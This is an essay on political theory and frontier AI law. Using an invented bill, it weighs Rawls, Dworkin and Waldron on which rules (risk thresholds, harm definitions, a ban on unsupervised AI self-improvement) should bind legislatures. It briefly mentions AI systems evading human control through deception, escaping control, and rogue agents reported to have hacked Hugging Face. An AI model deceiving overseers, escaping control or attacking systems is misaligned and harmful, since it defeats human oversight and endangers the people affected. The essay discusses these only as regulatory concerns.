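# Fundamental Principles and Legislative Choice in the Regulation of Frontier AI

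## What frontier AI regulation has to decide

Frontier AI consists of general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and helping to plan an experiment, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as recommending videos. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer count as frontier AI, even if its capabilities haven't changed. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems, and several legislatures have passed laws that apply to them.

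*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for such laws. Its definition is narrower, covering only highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The paper said that models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also reports that the EU's technology chief was warning of a repeat of the attack in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

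Anderljung and colleagues admitted that they could not say where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, and that the scope of regulation needed input from a wider range of people. More research would only partly resolve these questions. Testing can show how often a model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen, but two people who accept the same results may still disagree about whether the state should ban the model, because one gives more weight to the patients whom the same knowledge of biology could help.

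Such disagreements affect every part of a law's design. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort legislation by the harm it addresses, the considerations that shape the intervention and the actor it targets. They count six kinds of harm, including disinformation, biased decisions, security threats and psychological damage, and find few ways to address any of them without trade-offs. For example, restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its useful ones, and spreading AI among more developers may make enforcement harder.

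Every law on frontier AI therefore contains criteria that determine whom it covers, which harms count, and how much risk is acceptable. The dispute is over which of these criteria, if any, fall under a fundamental principle, a norm that binds the legislature itself, and which are matters for ordinary politics that can be reopened at each election.

### A test bill

A legislature is the assembly, usually elected, that makes law for a country or state, and a statute is a law it has passed. An agency is a government body that applies statutes and often writes detailed rules under them. Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside a statute or agency rule that conflicts with higher law, such as a constitution. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary statute, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority.

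The following bill is invented. No legislature has considered it, and it serves only as a common example.

- **(a) Coverage.** The law applies to any company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
- **(b) Harm.** A catastrophe is a single event, caused by a covered company's model, that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
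- **(c) Risk threshold.** No covered company may operate its models if the probability that they will cause a catastrophe within a year is higher than 1 in 10,000.
- **(d) Ban.** No company may let an AI system design and train a more capable successor without human approval at each stage.
- **(e) Amendment.** An agency may revise the figures in clause (a). Only the legislature may change the other clauses, by an ordinary majority for (b) and (c) and by two-thirds for (d).

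The figures in clauses (a) and (b) come from California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), though the statute counts serious injuries together with deaths. The figure in clause (c) is made up.

Clause (a) looks the most technical. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to a model's capability, and a company can know it before training starts. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports the same 10²⁶ figure in the notice for South Korea's enforcement decree. Anderljung and colleagues recommended computation only as a first way to find the relevant models, since better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading system. The revenue test exempts smaller firms because compliance costs weigh more on them, which is a judgment about fairness and competition. A company with revenue of $400 million falls outside the bill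 even if its model is identical to a larger rival's, and equally dangerous.

The choice in clause (b) lies partly in what the definition omits. A model that contributed to 40 deaths on each of ten occasions would never cause a catastrophe in the bill's sense, and neither would one that put a million people out of work. The number 50 is also open to bargaining, since no experiment on an AI model could show which threshold is correct. One California State Assembly committee analysis gives the threshold as more than 50 people, while another, apparently of an earlier draft, gives it as more than 100.

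Clause (c) requires both an estimate and a decision. Someone has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and competent people will differ widely because there are few or no past cases to count. Someone also has to decide how high a probability is tolerable, which even a perfect estimate would not settle. It also matters whether the limit applies to each company or to society as a whole. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under the Californian statute at about five to eight. If eight companies each reached the test bill's limit, and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,250, and the chance over ten years about 1 in 125. A legislature that found 1 in 10,000 tolerable for society as a whole would have to give each company a much stricter limit.

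The ban in clause (d) applies even when the probability of harm is very low or the benefit is large, whereas clause (c) lets a company do something dangerous as long as the danger stays below the threshold. American politicians have proposed bans of this kind. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, and another bill in preparation would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.

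The remaining question is who may revise these rules. Easy revision is attractive because AI changes quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia saying of a proposed three-year bar on state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But a rule that is easy to tighten is usually easy to loosen too, and the companies have an interest in loosening it. Clause (e) tries to allow easy tightening while preventing easy loosening, but it does not protect itself from repeal. Unless the constitution says otherwise, an ordinary majority could repeal clause (e) and then lift the ban.

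### What "fixed by principle" can mean

Suppose the legislature is about to relax the limit in clause (c) from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Three people object that principle should govern such a limit, but each means something different by "principle".

One is a legislator who thinks it wrong to expose people to a 1 in 100 chance of mass death for the sake of profits that go mostly to others. She treats the principle as a moral limit on how legislators may vote. She would vote against the change and think colleagues who supported it had acted unjustly. She would also oppose letting judges strike down the new figure, because they are no better than legislators at estimating such probabilities and voters cannot remove judges. If she loses the vote, she regards the law as unjust but still valid.

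The second objector, a lawyer, doubts that morality requires anything so exact. He thinks a decent legislator could vote for 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and perhaps even 1 in 100. He worries that each country will relax its figure to attract companies, until every country has a figure that none of them wanted. For the sake of stability, he therefore wants a constitutional or treaty norm that sets a number and that courts enforce against the legislature. He would accept almost any sensible number the parties could agree on.

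A voter in the gallery cares about who chooses the number. She has no opinion about what it should be and does not want courts to hold the legislature to one. She says people who must live with a risk should be able to elect and dismiss those who set its limit. She would accept a limit of 1 in 100 if the elected legislature voted for it after open debate, but not a limit of 1 in a million that a company adopted in an internal policy. This matters in practice because California's statute sets no maximum probability and instead requires large developers to publish how they define their own danger thresholds.

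These positions can combine. A rule about who decides may be a moral demand, a rule that courts enforce, or both. For example, the voter might want judges to strike out a figure that an agency set without authority, but to have no say over a figure set by the legislature. Someone else might reject all three positions and treat clause (c) as a policy choice, like a tax rate. Arguments about AI and fundamental principles go wrong when one side defends a moral limit and the other responds by objecting to judges enforcing it.

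Even a firm moral limit rarely determines the exact number a law should set. If principle forbids any figure looser than 1 in 1,000, many stricter figures remain. Principle may also rule out a limit of zero, which would outlaw every covered model and with it much useful work and research. The laws between these two bounds form the permissible range, from which a legislature may choose without injustice. Much of the disagreement is about how wide that range is for each clause.

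### Where binding law exists

As of 2 December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and a few American states have binding laws that cover frontier AI, either specifically or as part of a wider class of systems. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). South Korea began enforcing its law, which includes safety duties for "high-performance" AI, on 22 January 2026, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). California's statute has applied since January 2026. The laws of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according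 to Tam in *United States*. At the federal level, Tam finds mainly voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; the mandatory federal proposals have not become law. Australia is still preparing legislation on risk assessment and incident reporting, as 김 reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), and the EU is still seeking a global pact.

### Three families of answer

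The survey chapter *AI and Political Theory* (2026) groups philosophical work on AI under justice, democracy and rights. The narrower question of which criteria a majority may set as it likes has three kinds of answer, the last of which comes more from lawyers and policy analysts than from philosophers.

Theorists of justice begin with what people owe one another as free and equal members of a society. They derive rights and duties that no majority may override, and leave the rest to the legislature. The usual starting point is the American philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "constitutional essentials" for the structure of government and the equal basic rights that majorities must respect. A theorist of justice would ask whether any clause of the test bill affects such a right, for example the right of people outside the industry not to have their lives put at risk without adequate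 justification.

Theories of democratic authority start from reasonable disagreement, the lasting disagreement among people who reason competently and in good faith. This includes disagreement about justice, such as which rights exist and how far they extend. Proponents of these theories, the best known of whom is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, conclude that the fair way to settle such disagreements is a procedure that counts each person's view equally. They accept some principles as binding, above all those that protect the procedure, but are wary of preventing the legislature from deciding anything else.

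Designers of regulation start from the task and compare institutions by what each one knows, how fast it can act and whose pressure it has to withstand. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, want many interested parties to help write safety standards, through a process quick enough to keep pace with the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Such a designer might write clause (b) into the statute and let an agency revise clause (a) each year, because training methods change much faster than opinions about what counts as a catastrophe.

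## What principles of justice settle and what they leave open

Theories of justice seem to offer the sharpest division between what binds a legislature and what it may choose, and John Rawls developed the best-known of these theories. He asked which principles people would agree on if none of them knew who they would turn out to be. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, religious or not, cannot choose principles to favour herself. Rawls called this imagined meeting the original position and the participants' lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance.

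John Rawls argued that people in the original position would choose two principles. The liberty principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, the right to vote and the integrity of the person. The inequality principle permits social and economic inequalities only when everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the least advantaged benefit most. The condition about the least advantaged is called the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it requires a society to adopt the economic system that makes its worst-off class better off than any other feasible system, provided that basic liberties and fair opportunity stay intact. The liberty principle has priority, so a society may not give up basic liberties for economic gain.

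Neither principle mentions companies, agencies or the probability of a catastrophe. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) moves from the principles to particular laws through a four-stage sequence, in which imagined people consider different questions at each stage and learn more as they proceed.

### The four stages

People in the original position know how societies work in general, but not the course of history or which kinds of society exist. They could not know that anyone had invented computers, so the principles they choose cannot refer to AI.

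Next they become delegates to a constitutional convention. They still don't know their own social position, talents or values, but they learn general facts about their society, such as its resources, its level of economic development and its political culture. They also learn what beliefs, interests and tactics people are likely to bring to politics. The liberty principle is their main standard. They must protect liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, liberty of the person and equal political rights, and they pick the constitution that is most likely to produce just and effective laws among those that do so. A delegate today would know that a few companies train the leading AI models and have an interest in weak rules, but not whether she worked for one of them.

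At the legislative stage, a representative legislator judges proposed laws knowing the full range of economic and social facts but nothing about herself. She could find out what it costs to train a model and how much compliance burdens a small firm, but not whether she owns shares in OpenAI. She applies the inequality principle within the limits set by the constitution and the basic liberties. Most of the test bill seems to belong to this stage.

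Finally, judges and administrators apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Everyone now has access to all the facts. An agency deciding whether a company earned more than $500 million last year has to look at that company's finances, and it doesn't need a veil of ignorance because the rule already exists.

Rawls presents the sequence as a device for reasoning about justice, not as a description of real conventions and parliaments. Finding the best constitution also involves reasoning backwards from the laws each candidate would probably produce. *The four-stage sequence* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) describes the procedure as making justice progressively more determinate, until it fits a given society's circumstances.

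Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* has a gap that matters for laws about risk. In a lecture published by The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Rawls accepted the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's criticism that the book gave no satisfactory criterion for specifying the basic liberties further at the constitutional, legislative and judicial stages. A constitutional convention can agree to protect the integrity of the person and still have no guidance on how far to protect someone against a very small chance of death.

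### When a vote makes a law just

Even with perfect reasoning, the sequence often yields several acceptable laws. People differ reasonably about economic and social policy because their judgments rest on speculative theories, and Rawls thought that often the best anyone can say of such a policy is that it is not clearly unjust. He concluded that justice itself is indeterminate to that extent. All laws in the permissible range are equally just, in the sense that a representative legislator could have chosen any of them.

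A law inside the range becomes the just one for a society when its legislature enacts it in a way that a just constitution authorises. Rawls called this quasi-pure procedural justice. A fair lottery has no right winner until the draw determines one. A criminal trial has a right answer, since the accused either committed the crime or did not, and even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. Lawmaking resembles a trial because some results are wrong whatever the procedure, and a lottery because only the procedure can determine which of the remaining results is just.

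Suppose, with made-up bounds, that the permissible range for clause (c) runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If the legislature votes for 1 in 10,000, those who argued for 1 in 50,000 have lost a vote but suffered no injustice. A company that writes 1 in 50,000 into its internal policy has picked a stricter figure within the range, but nobody authorised it to choose for the public, so its figure does not settle what other people have to accept. The voter in the gallery, who cared about who sets the number, would agree with this. She would disagree with Rawls about a figure of 1 in 100, which on these bounds is unjust even after an open debate and a fair vote.

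Rawls did not regard the indeterminacy as a defect, because he wanted a theory that identified the graver wrongs clearly and left the rest to politics. But such a theory has to show where the permissible range ends. He expected that to be easy mainly for violations of equal liberty, such as a law denying women the vote, which are plain from a society's public institutions. The outer limit for clause (c) is hard to locate in the same way as the limits of just economic policy, even though lives depend on it.

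### Constitutional essentials and the test bill

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls restated the division using the idea of constitutional essentials. These include the powers of the legislature, executive and courts, the scope of majority rule, and basic rights such as the right to vote, liberty of conscience and the protections of the rule of law.

Many requirements of justice are not essentials. Rawls counted a social minimum that covers everyone's basic needs as an essential, but not the difference principle, which requires much more. In his view, a legislature that neglects the difference principle acts unjustly, but disputes about it belong to ordinary politics. If AI put a million people out of work, meeting their basic needs would be essential, while retraining schemes and taxes on automation would not.

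He gave four reasons for treating basic liberties differently from economic policy. First, the liberties secure equal citizenship and a fair political process, whereas economic policy keeps the distribution of income and opportunity fair. Second, settling the liberties is more urgent. Third, it is far easier to tell whether a society respects them. Fourth, people can more easily agree on what they should be, at least in outline. All four reasons support treating religious liberty as basic, which makes it an easy case, but the clauses of the test bill are harder.

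| Clause | Role | Urgency | Ease of checking | Ease of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coverage | Economic regulation | Low; a later vote can correct a bad figure | High; training records and company accounts give the answer | Low on the exact figures |
| (b) Harm | Mixed; ranks losses of life and property | Moderate | High after an event with one clear cause, otherwise low | High that mass death counts, low on the number |
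| (c) Risk threshold | Mixed; protects bodily integrity by regulating an industry | High | Very low | High that some limit should exist, low on the figure |
| (d) Ban | Mixed; protects human control and limits research | High if such systems could escape control, otherwise low | High for a missing approval, low for a careless one | Low |
| (e) Amendment | Political process | High; it governs changes to the other clauses | High | High on majority rule, low on the two-thirds requirement |

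The conflict is worst in clause (c). Few things are as urgent as protection from mass death, but a regulator could hardly tell from a company's record whether it had kept to the limit. A company whose true chance of causing a catastrophe was 1 in 100 each year, a hundred times what the clause allows, would still have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99.9 per cent for a company exactly at the limit. To be 95 per cent confident, from a clean record alone, that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 company-years of observation. With eight companies, that would take more than 3,700 years. Tests and near misses provide better evidence, but experts disagree about how to estimate a probability from near misses.

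Rawls did not rank the four reasons, so his theory gives no direct guidance for cases where they support different conclusions. One sensible approach is to separate them by purpose. Urgency and role are reasons to want a firm guarantee, while ease of checking and ease of agreement are reasons to think one would work, because citizens could see when the government had broken it. On that view, principle should fix the parts of clause (c) that people can check and broadly accept, which are that some limit exists, that companies must produce estimates, and that someone independent examines them. The figure of 1 in 10,000 would be left to the legislature. This is weaker than the court-enforced number that the lawyer in the first section wanted for the sake of stability.

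Clause (a) is a useful check on this reasoning because it is the easiest clause to verify but has a poor claim to be fundamental. A tax rate, too, is easy to verify without being fundamental. Clause (b) splits in much the same way as (c), since people can readily agree on its core but not on the number it contains.

Clause (e), the procedural one, comes closest to an ordinary constitutional essential. It decides who holds the power to change the law, and anyone can check whether it has been followed by counting the votes. Yet its two-thirds requirement for lifting the ban in clause (d) needs a special defence. Rawls held that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself. A two-thirds requirement lets just over a third of legislators block a change that most of their colleagues want, which reduces what citizens can do with their equal votes. A supporter would therefore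 have to argue that the ban protects basic liberties, for instance by keeping political power in human hands, and not just that it is good for the economy. Even a good argument from liberty would leave the practical weakness noted earlier, that an ordinary majority could repeal clause (e) itself.

### Arguments of principle and arguments of policy

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, drew a distinction that looks similar but classifies arguments instead of subjects. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), an argument of policy defends a decision by showing that it advances a goal of the whole community, as when a government subsidises aircraft makers to strengthen national defence. An argument of principle defends a decision by showing that it respects or secures a right of some person or group, as when a government forbids racial discrimination. Dworkin thought that legislatures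 may act on both kinds of argument, while judges in hard cases should rely on arguments of principle. A right, as he used the word, need not be absolute, but it must outweigh at least some ordinary gains to the community, because a right that gave way to any net benefit would add nothing to the calculation of benefits.

The number in clause (b) is hard to defend on principle. Someone an AI system kills along with 50 other people has no stronger right to life than someone who is its only victim. The threshold makes sense as policy, because regulators have limited time and very large disasters can overwhelm hospitals, insurers and governments. Someone could still object on principle that the bill ignores ten incidents with 40 deaths each. The strength of that objection depends on the rest of the law. If families can sue and prosecutors can act, the victims of smaller incidents keep their rights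 and lack only the bill's added protection.

A legislator could defend clause (c) with either kind of argument. She could say that 1 in 10,000 is the best balance between lives and the benefits of new technology, which is an argument of policy. She could also argue from principle that nobody may expose another person to more than a certain risk of death for profit, but the clause is badly drafted for that purpose. In a country of 340 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills 51 of them, spread evenly, gives each person about a 1 in 67 billion chance of dying. If the event would kill half the population, each person's chance is 1 in 20,000. Clause (c) permits both risks. A legislature protecting an individual right would limit the risk to each person, and might add a separate limit on the size of disasters as a matter of policy.

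Dworkin's distinction between principle and policy does not divide the clauses into two groups, but it can show when a clause does not match the reason offered for it. Waldron replies that people disagree about principle as deeply as they do about policy, which weakens the case for letting judges make the final decision on either.

### Voting on contested forecasts

A legislator with no settled estimate of the danger still has to decide how to vote. Rawls's idea of public reason concerns the kind of justification she owes to others. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from the fact that free societies always contain conflicting religious and philosophical views. When officials, judges or candidates argue in public about constitutional essentials or basic justice, they should rely on political values that other citizens could accept as free and equal people. Under his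 criterion of reciprocity, they must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and think that others might reasonably accept them. Rawls calls this a duty of civility, which is moral rather than legal because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech.

Rawls's requirement that legislators give political reasons does not cover every vote. If clause (a) is ordinary economic regulation, a legislator may support a higher revenue figure because her district has many small AI firms. If clause (c) touches the right to physical integrity, she needs political reasons for her vote on it. She could not rest that vote on a belief that God forbids the making of artificial minds. A colleague could not rest his on the belief that humanity exists to create a more intelligent successor, because Rawls places secular world views under the same restriction as religious ones. Both may mention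 their beliefs, provided that in due course they also give political reasons that are sufficient on their own.

Forecasts are harder to handle under public reason than world views are. In *Political Liberalism* Rawls said that public reason may draw on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. Estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI are almost always controversial. If the restriction shut out every disputed estimate, neither supporters nor opponents of the limit could appeal to how high or low the risk is. The restriction would still favor the opponents, because the bill would fail if nobody could argue for it.

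It seems better to apply the restriction to how people support a forecast. A legislator who believes the yearly risk is 1 in 50 should say which tests or incidents she relies on, what she assumes about future systems and what evidence would lower her figure. A colleague who believes it is 1 in 50,000 should do the same. Neither can meet this duty by citing a company's confidential evaluation that other members cannot examine. This goes beyond what Rawls wrote, but it fits his reason for the restriction, which is that citizens should be able to assess the grounds on which others exercise power over them. He also warned that organised interests distort deliberation through campaign money, and this applies with some force when the regulated companies also hold much of the evidence.

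The two legislators may still vote differently. If all sides have met the duty, Rawls holds that the majority's law is legitimate and binds even those who think another law would have been more reasonable. A member who voted for a stricter limit can therefore accept the enacted one as legitimate while continuing to call for its revision.

### How writers on AI have used Rawls

Most Rawlsian writing on AI concerns decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job, and its principles were not designed for small probabilities of disaster. In *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, Westerstrand (2024) derives guidelines for developers and governments directly from Rawls's principles. Under the highest-priority guideline, developers and deployers must ensure that an AI system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties, including freedom from physical assault and psychological oppression.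 Because this priority is strict, she rejects AI-powered mass surveillance even where it would help the least advantaged.

Giving basic liberties strict priority does not settle conflicts between them. Westerstrand discusses Apple's plan to scan iPhones for images of child sexual abuse. Many critics regarded the plan as a violation of fundamental rights, but the physical and psychological integrity of children is also a basic liberty. She answers that developers should first look for ways to protect children without mass surveillance, which is good advice but helps only when such ways exist.

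Probability creates a deeper problem for her leading guideline. No company can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never contribute to someone's death. If any chance of death counts as a threat, the guideline prohibits every such model, because under strict priority no economic benefit can compensate. If only a serious threat counts, somebody has to decide how serious, which is again the question in clause (c). One attempt to answer it is the maximin rule, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Westerstrand notes that the economist John Harsanyi criticised Rawls for relying on this rule in the original position.

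A separate dispute is about whom the principles bind. Rawls applied them to the basic structure, meaning the main political, economic and social institutions that shape people's prospects. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, argues that this structure now includes the providers of influential digital technologies, because they deeply affect people's lives and regulation alone cannot deal with that effect. She reports that the philosopher Iason Gabriel takes a similar position, describing the basic structure as a composite of human and technical systems. The opposing view, which she calls the coercive account and which Abraham Singer and others defend, is that only institutions with legal power to compel belong to the structure, and that the state should regulate companies from above.

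If Westerstrand is right, a company that runs a dangerous model in a country without AI laws may act unjustly even though it breaks no rule. On the coercive account, the failure would lie mainly with the legislature. Westerstrand's position would require companies to respect the limits of justice, but it would not give them authority to choose the public's risk threshold within those limits, a choice that Rawls's account of enactment reserves to a legislature. Westerstrand also concedes that Rawls's theory fits global technology badly. It was made for a single democratic society, and AI systems operate in many countries, some of them not democratic.

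*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) explicitly separates fixed criteria from tradeable ones. The paper is a preprint, posted before peer review, and discloses AI-assisted drafting. It draws on several theories of justice, including Rawls's, to propose a two-step rule. A reviewer first excludes any use of AI that fails minimum rights conditions, then compares the remaining options on performance and other criteria.

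One system for deciding welfare claims might be right 95 per cent of the time but allow no appeal, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and lets claimants appeal. A method that adds up points might favour the more accurate system. If a right of appeal is among the minimum conditions, Ahn's rule excludes the system without appeals before anyone compares accuracy. This is an advantage because a good total score can hide the loss of a right.

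The rule works well for conditions that a reviewer can answer with yes or no. But a limit on catastrophic risk has to contain a number, and whoever chooses the number has already weighed safety against benefit, a trade-off the condition was supposed to exclude. Ahn does require an independent justification for the minimum conditions, and nearly all of the difficulty with clause (c) is in providing one.

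Clause (d) is a better fit. Ahn's forbidden-boundary principle says that an AI agent must not take actions with outside consequences unless those actions fall within limits people authorised in advance. Ahn took inspiration from the passage in Genesis where God forbids the fruit of one tree, and offers it as a limited analogy, not as proof. A legislator bound by public reason would also have to avoid treating the passage as proof. The paper supports its case by argument alone and reports no implementation or experimental data.

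### Sorting when the facts are in dispute

All these schemes face an objection about facts. Suppose two legislators fully accept Rawls's theory, but one thinks the chance that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe this decade is 1 in 10, and the other thinks it is 1 in 10 million. The first groups clause (c) with the laws against assault, as a protection of bodily integrity. The second regards it as a costly industrial rule, and suspects that clause (d) interferes with freedom of thought by controlling research. They agree on every principle but disagree about which clauses fall under one. The sorting was meant to tell a majority, before it votes, what it may decide. If the sorting depends on a forecast, whoever wins the argument over the forecast also settles how much the majority may decide.

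Rawls's sequence does not help much here, since his delegates are given the general facts they need. The best reply comes from the constitutional scholar Frank Michelman, who developed Rawls's later theory in a 2022 book, the subject of *The Luxembourg Symposium on Frank Michelman's Constitutional Essentials*. According to the essay *just self government* (2023), Michelman holds that constitutional essentials, if stated abstractly enough, keep a core of shared meaning that lets citizens make claims on one another that they can all understand. Both legislators could accept, without giving up their forecasts, that the state must take reasonable steps to protect people from the deadly activities of others. The forecasts matter later, when the legislature decides which steps are reasonable. Where people cannot agree on a law's merits, Michelman reads Rawls as moving the question to procedure,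 so someone who thinks the figure in clause (c) is badly wrong may still have good reason to accept it as the product of an acceptable constitution.

An abstract duty of this kind still rules out some laws, such as a statute that forbids agencies to collect evidence about dangerous models, or one that excuses AI companies from all responsibility for deaths. Both legislators could see why these statutes would violate the duty. But the duty does not settle the choice between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

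*just self government* doubts that even the shared core is secure. It argues that people's agreement about central cases is contingent, citing research on prototype effects, the tendency to judge whether something belongs to a category by its likeness to a typical member. A typical threat to life is a man with a gun or a cracked dam. A model that helps a stranger design a virus resembles neither, so people who agree about the dam may not agree that the same duty extends to the model. The essay adds that the line between interpreting an old commitment and legislating a new one is unstable, and that Michelman himself has taken this as a reason to leave such questions to the people.

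## The democratic case for leaving criteria to legislatures

People who disagree about which clauses raise a question of principle still need a way to decide what the law will be. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that an elected legislature should decide by vote, even when rights are at stake, and that courts should have no power to overrule the result.

Waldron objects to strong judicial review, under which a court can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down. He does not object to weaker forms. A British court may declare that a statute raises a serious question of rights, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament changes it. In New Zealand, the attorney-general must warn parliament when a bill appears to conflict with the country's bill of rights. Waldron also does not challenge the power of courts to check the executive, so a judge could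 still stop the agency in the test bill from revising a figure that clause (e) reserves for the legislature.

### Waldron's argument

The argument applies only to a society that meets four conditions. Its democratic institutions, including a legislature elected by all adults, work reasonably well. So do its courts, which are independent and mostly unelected. Most of its citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights. Finally, they disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require. "Working well" refers to procedures such as fair elections, committee scrutiny and several rounds of debate. Waldron expects such a legislature to pass some unjust laws and such courts to make some unjust rulings.

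People who disagree about whether a law violates rights need a decision procedure that both sides have reason to accept. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights cannot settle their dispute, because applying it requires answering the very question they disagree about. Waldron considers two kinds of reason for choosing a procedure. Outcome-related reasons favour whichever procedure is more likely to reach the right answer. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to decide, whatever the answer. A parent, for example, is entitled to decide whether to discipline her child, even if a stranger on the bus would decide more wisely.

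Defenders of courts usually argue that courts reach better outcomes because judges see how a law affects a real person, work from the text of a bill of rights and give reasons. Waldron replies that the real person has largely disappeared by the time a case reaches the highest court, often because an advocacy group chose the plaintiff to represent a general issue. Legislators also give reasons, in debates that lawyers seldom study. He also thinks the text often distracts judges from the moral question. If an American company challenged clause (d), lawyers might spend most of the hearing on whether training a model counts as speech and very little on whether the model could escape human control. Waldron compares the British parliamentary debates on abortion in 1966 with American rulings on the subject, and finds that the legislators spent more of their time on the moral issues.

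A bill of rights can also mislead judges by what it omits. If it includes a right to property but no right to protection from industrial dangers, judges may give property too much weight. Waldron counts American courts' decisions to strike down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935 among the bad results of judicial review. He concludes that outcome-related reasons do not clearly favour courts or legislatures.

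Waldron thinks nearly all process-related reasons favour the legislature. Suppose a citizen on the losing side of clause (c) asks why a few hundred legislators got to decide, and why those who agreed with her did not get more weight. Waldron answers that she had an equal part in choosing the legislators, and that majority voting gives each view the greatest weight compatible with giving all views equal weight. This answer would be much weaker if nine judges had decided, because voters have at most an indirect part in choosing judges. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, and Waldron sees no fairness argument for that, since they represent nobody.

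Waldron cites the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only procedure that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters and both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. The two-thirds requirement in clause (e) favours keeping the ban in clause (d), so it doesn't treat both options alike. Defenders of such rules often mention Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Waldron answers that the comparison suits a society guarding against panic or weakness, but not one whose members have honestly changed their minds.

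A court could defend majority voting among judges on the ground that groups judge better than individuals. Condorcet showed in 1785 that this holds when each member is more likely than not to be right and the members err independently. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 9 judges will be right about 73 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 legislators about 98 per cent, so the theorem favours the larger body. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, the 101 legislators will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Their greater number would also help much less if they all relied on the same briefing from an AI company, because their errors would not be independent.

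Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, makes the main reply on outcomes. He thinks failing to protect a fundamental right may be a worse mistake than protecting it too much. If so, a society should skew its procedures against the worse mistake by giving both the legislature and the courts a veto over laws that may violate such rights. This reasoning suits a law that lets the police read AI researchers' private messages, but it fits clause (c) badly, because a veto can only remove a law, and a court that struck down the clause would leave companies with no limit. Where the absence of regulation is the greater danger to life, Fallon's reasoning counts against an extra veto.

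### Do the assumptions hold for frontier AI?

Lobbying is the most obvious reason to doubt that legislatures work well enough. Time reported in 2023, citing European Commission documents, that OpenAI had privately pressed officials for lighter duties on general-purpose systems while its chief executive publicly called for regulation. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on elections. These reports show how hard the industry tries to influence lawmakers, but not how often it succeeds. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's current statute, over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor vetoed it.

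Moving decisions to an agency may not help. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) argue in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* that agencies are in one respect more exposed to industry influence than legislatures, because they settle the details of a law with less publicity and hear more from organised industry than from the people it harms. Their main example is Louisiana's "Cancer Alley", where poor communities still breathe carcinogenic air despite many attempts at regulation. AI companies could gain similar influence when an agency revises the figures in clause (a), because they would follow every revision and few voters would.

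Legislators' lack of technical knowledge is a separate weakness. In 1995 the United States Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had written technical reports for members since the 1970s. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over part of that work. But legislatures can get expertise from outside. After the veto in California, the governor asked a group of academics for a report on frontier AI, and legislators drew on it in writing their 2025 statute. Judges usually know no more about machine learning than legislators do, and they depend heavily on the experts the parties call.

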